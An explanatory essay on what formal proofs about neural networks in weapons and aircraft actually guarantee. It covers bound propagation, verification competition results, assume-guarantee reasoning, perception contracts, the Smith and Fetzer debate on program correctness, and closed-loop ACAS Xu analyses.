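# What Neural Network Proofs for Fielded Weapons Assume, and What the Law Makes of Them

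## What does it mean to prove something about a neural network in a weapon?

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that a model of the network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Researchers have developed the technique mostly on aircraft controllers and image classifiers. It matters for weapons because drones and munitions are beginning to use neural networks, and nobody can test such a weapon in every situation it might meet.

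A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers in it. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or a speed and a bearing, and returns another list, which might hold a score for each kind of object or a command to a steering fin. The input passes through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The most common such function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs on a collection of examples come close to the desired ones. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows, and inspecting the weights rarely reveals it.

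People usually find out what a network does by running it on sample inputs, which leaves the inputs between the samples unchecked. Testing every combination of a hundred values for each of five inputs takes ten billion runs, and the network could still misbehave between two neighbouring grid points. Cleverer searches help, but they can miss violations too. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification programs that included 60 problems built to test this. In some of them, the designers hid violations where a standard search that follows the network's slope towards bad outputs tends to miss them. One deliberately simple entrant relied on that kind of search and found no violations, while the contest's winner found 45.

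### The standard form

Nearly every result in this field states that, for every input x in a set D, the output f(x) of the network f satisfies a condition P. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe D as a precondition and P as a postcondition, and note that both usually consist of linear bounds on numbers.

The oldest benchmark in the field, for example, comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and has 45 small networks. Each network takes five measurements of an encounter with an intruding aircraft (distance, angles and speeds) and scores five possible advisories, from a strong left turn to "clear of conflict". One property its engineers wrote down is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and closing. To make this provable, they turned "directly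 ahead and closing" into ranges for the five measurements, and these ranges are D. P requires that "clear of conflict" does not have the winning score.

For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines D as the set of all inputs within a small distance ε of one reference image, and P as the requirement that they all get the reference image's label.

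In the ACAS Xu statement, x is a list of five numbers. The statement doesn't mention aircraft or radar, so proving it doesn't show whether a real encounter would produce those numbers. Engineers connect the proof to real encounters with an assume-guarantee rule, which requires anything the proof about one component assumes to be established separately.

A verifier can report that a property holds, give a counterexample, or answer "unknown". Szász and colleagues call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. For safety, soundness is the one that matters, but it is easy to achieve on its own, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound.

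### How bound propagation proves it

Checking a ReLU network exactly is hard because each neuron can be either on or off, so the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2^300 combinations. Bound propagation avoids most of that work by passing the whole set D through the network layer by layer, tracking only limits on each neuron's value.

Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y. The first neuron computes ReLU(2x − 1), the second computes ReLU(x + 1), and y is the second minus the first. Let D be every x from 0 to 1, and let P be "y is at least 0.5". Over D, 2x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. x + 1 runs from 1 to 2, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. From these two ranges, y must lie between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2. This proves that y never exceeds 2 for any of the infinitely many inputs in D, but it does not prove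 P, because the lower bound of 0 is less than 0.5.

P is still true, because y never falls below 1. The calculation failed to show this because it paired the first neuron at its largest, which needs x = 1, with the second at its smallest, which needs x = 0. One standard repair is to split D. For x from 0 to 0.5, the first neuron is always 0, so y is at least 1. For x from 0.5 to 1, the first neuron is at most 1 and the second is at least 1.5, so y is at least 0.5. P therefore holds on both halves, which completes the proof. The other standard repair is to bound the neurons with sloping lines instead of fixed numbers. Over D, ReLU(2x − 1) never exceeds x, so y is at least (x + 1) − x, which is 1 everywhere, so there is no need to split D. The best current tools combine the two repairs and run them on graphics processors.

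As *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the method is sound because it replaces each operation with an approximate version whose result contains all the true outputs. If the enlarged set satisfies the property, the true network must satisfy it too. But because the set is enlarged, the method occasionally returns "unknown" for a property that is true, as in the first pass above.

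### Which weapon functions fit the form

A function is a candidate for proof if someone can write D and P in the numbers that the network handles. Most published examples come from civil aviation, cars and laboratory image sets. The same mathematics applies to weapons, but the particular results don't carry over, so what follows for weapons is an extrapolation.

Flight control is well suited to this kind of proof. In one problem set in the 2026 competition, tools had to determine whether a tiny neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable within a given region. The two leading tools settled all 80 cases, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The designers had made the problem easier by replacing the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. Collision avoidance is also suitable, as ACAS Xu shows, and drones attacking in a group would need something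 like it. In terminal guidance, the last seconds of a munition's flight, a network might turn seeker measurements into steering commands. A provable property could be that the commanded turn stays within the airframe's limits for every target bearing and closing speed in given ranges.

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the weapons it governs to complete engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to terminate the engagement or seek the operator's input. An abort rule such as "for every position outside the authorised area, the output is abort" has the standard form, but a sensible designer would probably write it in ordinary code instead of using the network. An abort that depends on recognising something in an image is a harder case.

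The property most people would want, "the weapon strikes only lawful targets", does not have this form. Suppose two trucks look identical to the seeker, but one carries shells to the front and the other carries flour to a village. The pixels are the same, so the input x and the output f(x) are the same, and the network picks both trucks or neither, whatever its weights. A network that provably never picks the flour truck therefore never picks the truck carrying shells either.

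Better sensors might tell these two trucks apart, but lawfulness also depends on things no sensor measures, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military advantage. Even for plainer categories like "tank", nobody has a formula for D. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases there is no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will meet. They call the distance between the objects a larger program deals with and the lists of numbers its network computes on the "embedding gap". *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026), a study of an airborne wildfire detector, similarly notes that a network learned from data comes without a direct formal specification, so people have to invent the properties separately.

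Researchers can still prove more modest properties, for instance that a network gives the label "tank" to every image very close to a photograph that a person has labelled "tank". They can go a little further by adding a second network that generates images. In one of the competition's problem sets, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks that another network estimates that distance correctly across a range of settings. A proof can then cover a meaningful quantity such as distance, provided that the generator draws what a camera would see. But this works because distance is a setting on the generator, and it's hard to imagine a setting for "lawful".

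The law leaves that judgement to states and to the people who plan attacks. The two most relevant duties are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires states to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Article 57 requires those planning an attack to take feasible precautions to verify targets and limit civilian harm.

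### What current tools can handle

The 2026 competition reasonably represents the state of the art. The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on five of the competition's problem sets, according to Ladner and colleagues.

| Problem set | Parameters | What varies within D | Proved | Counterexample | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | five flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
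| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | from one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | every pixel, by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | every pixel, slightly | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is nearly two thousand times the size of the transformers, yet the tool settled every question about it, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. The camera movements in the fourth row are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than the vibration of anything that flies. Architecture also affects difficulty. Transformers, the design behind today's large language models and many vision systems, contain an operation called self-attention. *Precise Verification of Transformers through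 ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) traces the difficulty to the products of variables and the softmax function that self-attention introduces, which are both hard to enclose between straight lines. The networks in the third row are cut-down models and label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

The object detector in the competition is perhaps the closest thing to a weapon's seeker. The winning tool proved 66 of 72 properties of it, but the designers had shrunk the network for the purpose, and its input images are 52 by 52 pixels.

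The contest allows only minutes for most problems, while a weapons developer could allow months. The extra time would surely settle more cases. It's less clear that it would change the overall conclusion, because developers also give up accuracy to get provable networks. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. One of the better ones labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, on a task where ordinary networks exceed 95%, and α,β-CROWN could certify its answers as both correct and robust for 66%. With a perturbation four times as large, those figures dropped to 57% and 35% for the same design.

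Soundness on paper also doesn't guarantee a correct program. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the judges marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. That figure overstates the problem somewhat, because the tool with the most such answers, 955, had a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, which doesn't amount to proving falsehoods. The winner had one such answer. But the judges often don't know the right answer in advance, so a false "proved" may go unnoticed unless another tool produces a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported all 200 transformer properties as proved, while the winner reported 123. ACT may be better at transformers, but the problem set's designers had filtered out cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also had ten answers marked wrong elsewhere.

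Vibecheck, the tool in second place, had no answers marked wrong. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Good verifiers are evidently getting easier to write, which makes it more important to check their answers independently. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output its proof for a separate program to check.

### The public record on weapons

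A short search of public sources found no fielded weapon containing a neural network about which anything has been formally proved. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since arms makers publish little about their software and a classified programme would not appear in public sources.

The wildfire detector is the closest public case. Refaeli and colleagues work partly at Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms manufacturer, and their network of 92,481 parameters looks for small hot spots in aerial infrared images, a task with clear military parallels. They first tested whether the network's confidence stays at or above its starting level as a fire gets brighter, as it should. The verifier proved this for 1,134 of 2,011 samples and found counterexamples for the other 877. Each proof covers one recorded background and one fire pattern, with only brightness varying. They then tested whether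 detection survives the blur that differs between sensors, with four quantities varying together. The verifier produced 548 proofs and 212 counterexamples, and timed out on 1,251 queries, each with a four-hour limit. The paper describes the detector in one place as under consideration for aircraft and in another as already deployed.

Proofs about conventional military software have got much further. DARPA (2025), the Pentagon's research agency, reports that a team of hackers could take over the systems in one of its programmes at the start, but later failed when they attacked a Little Bird helicopter that was running formally verified software and flying with two pilots aboard. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announces similar tools for the existing source code of the MQ-9 Reaper drone. Neither account mentions a proof about a neural network, and an opinion article in Defense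 One (2025) describes extending such certainty to AI-powered weapons as work still to be done.

Some advertised "proofs" are of a different kind. A supplier's notice in Defense and Munitions offers cryptographic proofs attached to the outputs of AI in defence systems. Such a proof can show that a particular computation ran on particular data, but the network's answer may still be wrong.

There is also reason to expect that the first proofs in weapons will be about a component that checks the network rather than the network itself. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) judge neural flight controllers "difficult or impossible to certify" under the US military's airworthiness criteria. They turn to run time assurance, in which a simpler component checks the network's commands and overrides the unsafe ones. The simpler component's properties are much easier to prove.

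## How does a proof depend on its assumptions?

Suppose a neural network steers a drone, and a short separate program has to brake the drone before it leaves its authorised area. This invented example is simple enough to prove by hand, but its proof can go wrong in most of the ways that larger proofs can.

The drone flies straight at the boundary at v = 30 m/s. When the program gives the order to brake, nothing happens for t = 0.2 s, and then the drone slows at a = 6 m/s² until it stops. The program's only information about the boundary is a measured distance, which may be wrong by up to e = 5 m. During the delay the drone covers vt = 6 m, and braking takes another v²/(2a) = 900/12 = 75 m. It therefore needs 81 m, and the designers add 5 m to allow for the position error. The program brakes when the measured distance falls to

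v²/(2a) + vt + e = 75 + 6 + 5 = 86 m.

The proof takes two lines. If the measured distance is 86 m, the true distance is at least 86 − 5 = 81 m. The drone needs 81 m to stop, so it stops at or before the boundary.

The proof has no mistakes, but its conclusion depends on all four numbers being correct. The table shows the worst result when one of them is wrong and the program still brakes at a measured distance of 86 m.

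| What changes | True distance left at the order to brake | Distance needed | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81 m | 81 m | 0 m |
| Position error of 40 m | 46 m | 81 m | 35 m |
| Braking of only 5 m/s² | 81 m | 96 m | 15 m |
| Delay of 0.5 s | 81 m | 90 m | 9 m |

The overshoots add up, so a drone with all three faults could end up 59 m past the boundary. With the position error alone, it would cross the boundary at about 20 m/s.

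Some of these faults are easier to find than others. With the weaker brakes, the drone needs 96 m to stop and never has more than 91 m, even when the position error is in its favour, so it overshoots on every flight. With the longer delay, it needs 90 m, so it can stop with up to a metre to spare when the position error is in its favour, and a tester might not notice the fault.

The proof also makes assumptions that the formula leaves out. It assumes that the program reads the distance continuously. If the program reads it ten times a second, the drone can travel 3 m between readings, and the 86 m figure does not include that distance. The proof also assumes still air and a map that places the boundary correctly.

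### The assume-guarantee rule

Researchers write a conditional guarantee as a triple (A, M, P), where A is an assumption, M is a component and P is a property. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), the triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. For the drone, A is "the measured distance is never wrong by more than 5 m", M is the braking program together with the way the drone moves, and P is "the drone never crosses the boundary".

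The braking rate and the delay don't appear in this A. They are in the model M, because M is a set of equations that represents the actual drone. The stated assumptions are therefore never a full list of what the proof depends on, and a reader also has to look at the model.

The assume-guarantee rule combines two results about two components:

- M1 satisfies P if A holds, written (A, M1, P).
- M2 satisfies A whatever happens, written (true, M2, A).
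- Therefore M1 and M2 together satisfy P, written (true, M1 ∥ M2, P).

Here M2 is whatever produces the measured distance, perhaps a satellite receiver or a camera with a neural network behind it. Proving the second line discharges the assumption, so the "true" in the conclusion means that no stated assumption remains. The conclusion is still about the two models, and it applies to a real drone only as far as they describe it.

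The rule lets engineers avoid analysing a whole system at once, which is usually hopeless. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) illustrates it with a car that has to stop at traffic lights. P requires that the car's speed reach zero within three seconds when the light is red. Engineers would prove that the brakes and vehicle meet this limit whenever the perception network reports red. They would also have to prove that the network reports red whenever the light is red.

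The network's half is much harder, because no formula defines "red light" or "tank". The white paper proposes proving it piece by piece. A program finds a cluster of training images with the same label and draws a boundary around it, and a verifier then tries to prove that the network gives that label to everything inside. The white paper calls the resulting evidence "conditional" because it gives no guarantee for images outside every such region. The car needs a safe fallback for those images. The researchers had already tried the method on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, where they proved 177 regions safe. In 125 of them the network never gives a wrong advisory, and in the other 52 it never gives particular wrong ones. The white paper also notes that a realistic P would need a condition on how far away the car is when the light changes, which it leaves out for simplicity.

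The simple rule fails if each component relies on the other. Suppose the drone's position estimate is accurate only while the drone flies smoothly, and the drone flies smoothly only while the estimate is accurate. Both statements can be true even if the estimate is inaccurate and the flight is not smooth. The usual repair is to argue step by step in time, starting from an accurate estimate and showing that if the estimate has been accurate and the flight smooth up to some moment, both remain so at the next. This works, but it adds the drone's state at launch to the assumptions.

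### What happens when the assumption is false

In logic, "if A, then P" is true whenever A is false. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for checking systems with learned components, applies this rule to individual runs. A run satisfies a contract if the contract's assumption implies its guarantee, so any run that breaks the assumption satisfies the contract. If jamming breaks the braking contract's assumption by shifting the drone's measured position by 40 m, the flight satisfies the contract even if the drone crosses the boundary.

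The proof remains valid in such a case, but it gives no information about that flight. A 40 m error in the other direction also violates A, and it makes the drone brake much too early and stop at least 45 m short of the boundary.

*ScenicProver* defines the probability that a system satisfies its contract so that runs in which the assumption was false count as satisfying it. Suppose jamming makes the assumption false on 90 of 100 test flights, and the drone overshoots on five of the other 10. The contract then holds on 95 of the 100 flights, whatever the drone did on the 90 jammed ones, although the drone failed half the time when the guarantee applied. This is the usual definition and there is nothing wrong with it, but "95% of runs satisfied the contract" means very little without the number of runs in which the assumption held.

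In the extreme case, A is never true and the guarantee is empty, which can happen by accident. Suppose one engineer records the drone's braking as a negative acceleration and another adds a condition that the same number must be positive. No drone satisfies both conditions, so a verifier can prove that every drone satisfying them stops before the boundary, and also that every such drone crosses it. A simple safeguard is to find one concrete case in which all the assumptions hold, or to try to prove something absurd from them, which should fail.

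Contradictory assumptions are easy to catch once somebody looks for them. A harder problem is an assumption that could be true but rarely holds where the weapon operates. The braking proof might apply to every flight over a test range but to hardly any near an enemy jammer, even though the mathematics is the same.

Assumptions about perception also tend to go unstated. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) sorts the assumptions that researchers attach to guarantees about cyber-physical systems, which are machines under computer control. It finds that perception assumptions accompany safety guarantees less often than they accompany guarantees of feasibility or performance, even though perception errors are a well-known cause of unsafe behaviour. The paper's explanation is that many analyses rely on accurate sensing without stating it as an assumption. Some of the systems with safety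 guarantees may instead depend less on perception, and a count of this kind can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### The weakest assumption

A stricter assumption makes it easier to prove M1 safe but harder to prove that M2 meets the assumption. So it helps to know the weakest assumption, the most permissive one that still guarantees P.

For the drone, the single condition is that e + vt + v²/(2a) is at most 86 m. This allows more combinations of values than separate limits on each variable would. For example, a drone that actually brakes at a = 7.5 m/s² needs only 66 m to stop, so the condition still holds with a position error e of 20 m.

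Păsăreanu and Mangal's group worked out the weakest assumption for an experimental system called TaxiNet, which keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer neural network uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is pointing. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The two safety properties, supplied by an industry partner, are that the aircraft never gets more than 8 m from the line and never turns more than 35° away from it.

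Păsăreanu and colleagues left the camera and the network out of the analysis altogether. They divided the taxiway into three bands (left, centre and right) and the aircraft's heading into three ranges, which gave a model of the controller and the aircraft with 99 states. They first checked that the aircraft stays safe if the perception is perfect, which it does. Then they let the network report anything at all, however wrong, and worked backwards from the accidents:

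1. Mark every state in which the aircraft has broken one of the two limits.
2. Mark every earlier state from which no choice of report could prevent that.
3. Forbid every sequence of reports that could lead to a marked state.

The sequences that remain are the weakest assumption. If the assumption can refer to both the true position and the reported one, it is provably exact, meaning that a perception system satisfies it if and only if the modelled aircraft stays safe. A second version refers only to the reports, which makes it more useful on board, where nobody knows the true position. It is stricter, and for some systems it could be empty, because no sequence of reports would be enough to ensure safety. For TaxiNet it isn't empty and has seven states. The method also works with finer divisions. With 101 bands, the model grew to 92,709 states, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

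The results can be turned into requirements for the network that are less demanding than always being right. Suppose the aircraft is 2.7 to 8 m to the right of the line and pointing about 12° to 35° further right, so it has to turn left. The network may wrongly report that the aircraft is in the centre band, provided it still reports the rightward heading, because the controller then turns left anyway. If it reports "centred and straight", the controller steers straight ahead and the aircraft breaks a limit.

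A network that reports "centred and straight" for every picture, including a black one, satisfies the reports-only version of the assumption, because the modelled aircraft starts out centred and straight and stays that way unless steered. A real aircraft would drift at the first gust of wind. The assumption is the weakest one for that model of the aircraft, and a model that included wind would produce a different one.

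Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore proved one half of the rule. The other half requires a proof that the camera and the network satisfy the assumption. They call this infeasible because the network is too complex, and the camera and the random conditions around it are too difficult to describe mathematically. Instead, they ran the network on 11,108 representative images and counted its errors. It recognised the centre band 96% of the time. It also misplaced aircraft into the centre band, from the left band 68% of the time and from the right band 40% of the time.

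They used such counts to calculate how likely the system is to violate the assumption at some point while taxiing. For both of the networks they compared, the probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer, although it rises more slowly for the more accurate one. Any constant risk per step has this effect. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance per step comes to 63% over a thousand independent steps. The system can violate the assumption without the aircraft leaving the taxiway, and in their design a monitor stops the aircraft when a violation occurs. But if half of a system is proved and the other half is only sampled, its safety case is statistical, however rigorous the proof is.

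A munition's last few seconds contain far fewer steps than an aircraft's taxiing, so there should be fewer chances for error. But this is an extrapolation from a civil system, and a seeker's error rates might be much lower or much higher than TaxiNet's.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a limit on estimation error that is enough for safety. For every true state x, it gives a set C(x) of acceptable reports. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it with two conditions, for a region R of states in which the system is safe and from which it can stay safe:

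- Conformance: for every state x in R and every environment in a stated range, the report that the perception system actually gives lies in C(x).
- Correctness: for every state x in R, if the controller receives any report in C(x), the next state is also in R.

In the drone example, C(x) contains every distance within 5 m of the true one. The two-line proof establishes correctness. Conformance is the claim that the position estimate is accurate to within 5 m.

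In practice, researchers prove correctness and test conformance. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) describes an early version of this approach, in which an algorithm learns from data what the perception system typically reports in each state and centres C(x) there. The algorithm then adjusts the set's size and shape until a program analysis tool can show that the control software stays safe. The limits therefore come largely from what the controller can tolerate. The researchers measure separately, on examples, whether the network stays within them.

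The "stated range" of environments is also an assumption, and looking for a contract can reveal where that range should end. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studied an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. Its method finds conditions under which each can do this safely and conditions that might make it unsafe, such as a low sun.

Miao and colleagues give some idea of how much depends on conformance. They collected 45 simulated driving scenarios, in various kinds of weather, in which a cruise control system with learned perception had violated its safety requirement. They then used a contract in reverse to work out which true states could have produced a given report, and had the controller act on the most dangerous of them. This kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios and made the corrected trips only 2.8% longer on average. They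 link the other 12 to a contract that did not fully conform, because they had built it from data with another neural network. They chose only scenarios that were already failures, so 12 out of 45 is not an estimate of how often such a contract fails in normal driving, but it does show that the untested part of a contract can determine whether the car stays safe.

### Smith and the moonrise

Computer scientists argued about the limits of proofs long before they had neural networks to verify. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States after the moon rose and reflected the station's radar signals. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe the report, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York that day.

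Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof of the warning system's program would not have prevented the false alarm. Programmers write both the program and its specification, the formal description of what the program should do, in terms of the same model of the world, and every model leaves most of the world out. A proof shows that the program and the specification agree. If the model has no moon in it, they can agree perfectly and the system will still report a missile attack. Smith thinks computer scientists should call this agreement "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He adds that simulations don't avoid the problem, because they run on models too.

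One of his examples is a program that should split a number C into two factors. The specification requires two numbers A and B with A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, with a valid proof of correctness. If the programmer adds the condition that neither number may be 1, the program might return −1 and −14.

Another example is a contract for a refrigerator. The buyer specifies the temperature, power consumption and volume, but doesn't think to specify that it mustn't fling objects across the kitchen. The supplier likewise can't list everything a customer shouldn't do, such as running a toaster inside the refrigerator, which would stop it from staying cold. People fill these gaps with common sense, which a verifier doesn't have.

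In the language of triples, the Thule system depended on an assumption roughly like "anything that returns this kind of echo is a missile", which nobody had verified. A defender of proofs might reply that writing the assumption down would have made somebody think of the moon. Smith agrees that attempting a proof forces people to spell out their model and exposes many simple bugs, but he sees no reason to believe that it would have exposed this one. The braking example gives some support to both views, because anyone who writes out the formula has to think about delays and braking rates but can easily forget the time between two readings.

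### Fetzer and the replies

Smith was mainly worried about the world outside the computer. The philosopher James Fetzer went further, with an objection that applies to the computer itself. *Program Verification* (Fetzer 1988) argues that only algorithms, which are abstract logical structures, are suitable for deductive proof, because a running program is part of a physical process and people can only learn about physical processes from experience. Fetzer concludes that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing what programs do is "not even a theoretical possibility".

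In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said he was attacking a straw man, because nobody in the field claimed to offer absolute guarantees about physical machines, and many technical papers carefully set out the limits of their proofs.

Fetzer answered that he had been attacking the views of C.A.R. Hoare, one of the field's founders. Hoare had called programming "an exact science", in which one can in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. But University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?* reproduces the full sentence, which includes the words "in any given environment". Hoare also wrote elsewhere that the confidence a proof can give is limited by "the reliability of the electronics". So the ten had some grounds for saying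 that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, although Hoare's bolder sentences made his view easy to misread.

In the same reply, Fetzer described cruise missiles whose software reprograms itself on the way to the target, and sarcastically suggested that his critics might ride along and verify each new program as it appeared. A proof covers only the program that somebody analysed, so it no longer applies if the program changes in flight.

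Other critics disputed the argument itself. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes a reply by Bevier, Smith (a different Smith) and Young, who held that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that Fetzer's objection hardly matters. They added that if no mathematical model could describe anything physical, physical science would be impossible too. Barwise, a logician, largely agrees. He treats program verification as applied mathematics, with the same strengths and weaknesses as any other kind. A theorem about a model is good evidence about the world if there is good evidence that the model fits. He calls mistaking the model for the thing itself the "Fallacy of Identification", and he thinks both sides commit it.

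Barwise is much less confident about whole systems. People build computers and understand them well, so their models of computers are better than most. Their models of a computer's surroundings and users are far worse, and he expects unforeseen situations to be a constant danger in applications such as air traffic control. Smith agrees. For weapons, this is the most important part of the debate, because a weapon's surroundings include people trying to make it fail.

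Another answer to Fetzer is purely logical. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, points out that some specifications are true whatever happens. Any real program on any real machine provably meets such a specification, so Fetzer's claim is false as stated. The refutation works, but a specification that every program meets is useless. The guarantee is empty again, this time because P is always true rather than because A is impossible.

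The two sides were closer than their tone suggested. In a later online exchange, Fetzer insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against him, later wrote in a magazine column, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is almost exactly Smith's position.

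Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, holds that each assumption behind a proof "needs to be addressed somehow", though not necessarily by a proof. He thinks Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. His example is seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof of its functions. Its developers still test the parts the proof assumes to be correct, the configurations it doesn't cover, the timing, and whether the kernel's interface is what they intended. Paulson says the evidence suggests that people don't find bugs in the verified code itself.

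According to Barwise, an assumption that is nearly true gives a guarantee that is nearly true if the world is "continuous enough". The drone's brakes meet that condition, since braking at 5.9 m/s² instead of 6 causes an overshoot of at most 1.3 m. Software often doesn't meet it, and Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Neural networks that classify images can also fail the condition, because a change too small for a person to see can switch the label from one object to another. Local robustness proofs rule out such switches only near the images that someone chose to check.

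## What do proofs assume about how the vehicle moves and what it will meet?

A proof about a single network output covers only one moment, but a vehicle's safety depends on a long series of outputs, because each command moves the vehicle and so changes the next input. Closed-loop verification analyzes the whole series by combining the network with a plant model, a set of equations describing how the vehicle responds to commands, and often with a model of other vehicles nearby.

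### From one output to a whole flight

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of such a system as

next state = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ.

Here x is a list of numbers that describes the vehicle, such as its position, speed and heading. F(x) is how fast those numbers would change without any command, u(x) is the network's command, and B turns the command into its effect on the vehicle. ε is a disturbance, such as a gust, that can take any value in a stated set, and δ is the length of the step. Applying the formula to every possible starting state gives the reachable set, which is the set of states the vehicle could be in one step later. Repeating this gives a reachable set for each later step. The system is safe if none of these sets contains an unsafe state and the vehicle reaches its goal from every starting state within a fixed number of steps.

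As in bound propagation, tools usually calculate sets that are larger than the true ones, and in a closed loop the excess can grow with every step. Suppose a drone is within 1 m of its planned line, and every second its controller moves it halfway back. After one second it is within 0.5 m of the line. A crude calculation bounds the position (−1 to 1) and the correction (−0.5 to 0.5) separately, which gives a bound of 1.5 m. After ten seconds the crude bound is 58 m, although the drone is within a millimetre of the line. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that early tools for networks in a closed loop often had large errors of this kind.

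Newer tools track how each state depends on earlier ones. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett built one called CLIPPER and compared it with five others on 12 standard problems. The required property is true in eight of the 12, and CLIPPER proved six of those. No tool proved the other two, which involve a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft docking in two dimensions. The proofs apply to simplified models of the systems, because the comparison replaced continuous motion with jumps from one time step to the next.

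*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a proof, developed with Stanford researchers, that a network would eventually dock a spacecraft from anywhere in a bounded region and would never dock too fast. But the programme's team see such proofs as limited to systems with few inputs and outputs and fairly simple dynamics.

Researchers often prove a simpler property when their tools can't handle the one they want. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) ideally wanted to prove that a drone starting anywhere would eventually come close to its target path and stay there. It replaced this with two simpler properties. The first is that the network never commands a large deviation from the path, which leaves out the drone's motion. The second is that the drone gets near the path within a fixed time, and it doesn't cover what the drone does after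 that.

### What the early ACAS Xu proofs covered

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the best-studied case of the difference between single outputs and safety over time. Its designers first computed the best advisory for each kind of encounter and stored the results in a table. The table needed more than 2 GB of memory, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 neural networks to imitate it, which together take up less than 3 MB. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height (nine values).

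*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier for ReLU networks and used it to check ten properties of these 45 networks. The verifier proved the earlier example, that a network never advises "clear of conflict" for an intruder directly ahead and closing, for all 42 networks to which it applied. Another property, that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, was false for 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable. A third check found an input for which a network's output differed from the original table, and a fourth ran out of time.

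All ten properties concern single outputs. A network can satisfy the property about an intruder ahead and still advise the turn too late or in the wrong direction, or change its advice a second later. Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft following the advice avoids collisions, and left that to future work.

### What happened when the aircraft moved

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, took on that work. They made five assumptions about the aircraft:

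- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- The aircraft that carries the system flies at constant speed and adjusts its heading once a second.
- Its turns are exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.
- Its sensors make no errors.
- It follows every advisory exactly and immediately.

All five assumptions make the system's job easier. They would weaken a proof of safety, since real intruders turn and pilots hesitate. But they make any failure stronger evidence against the system, because nobody can blame it on a bad sensor or a slow pilot.

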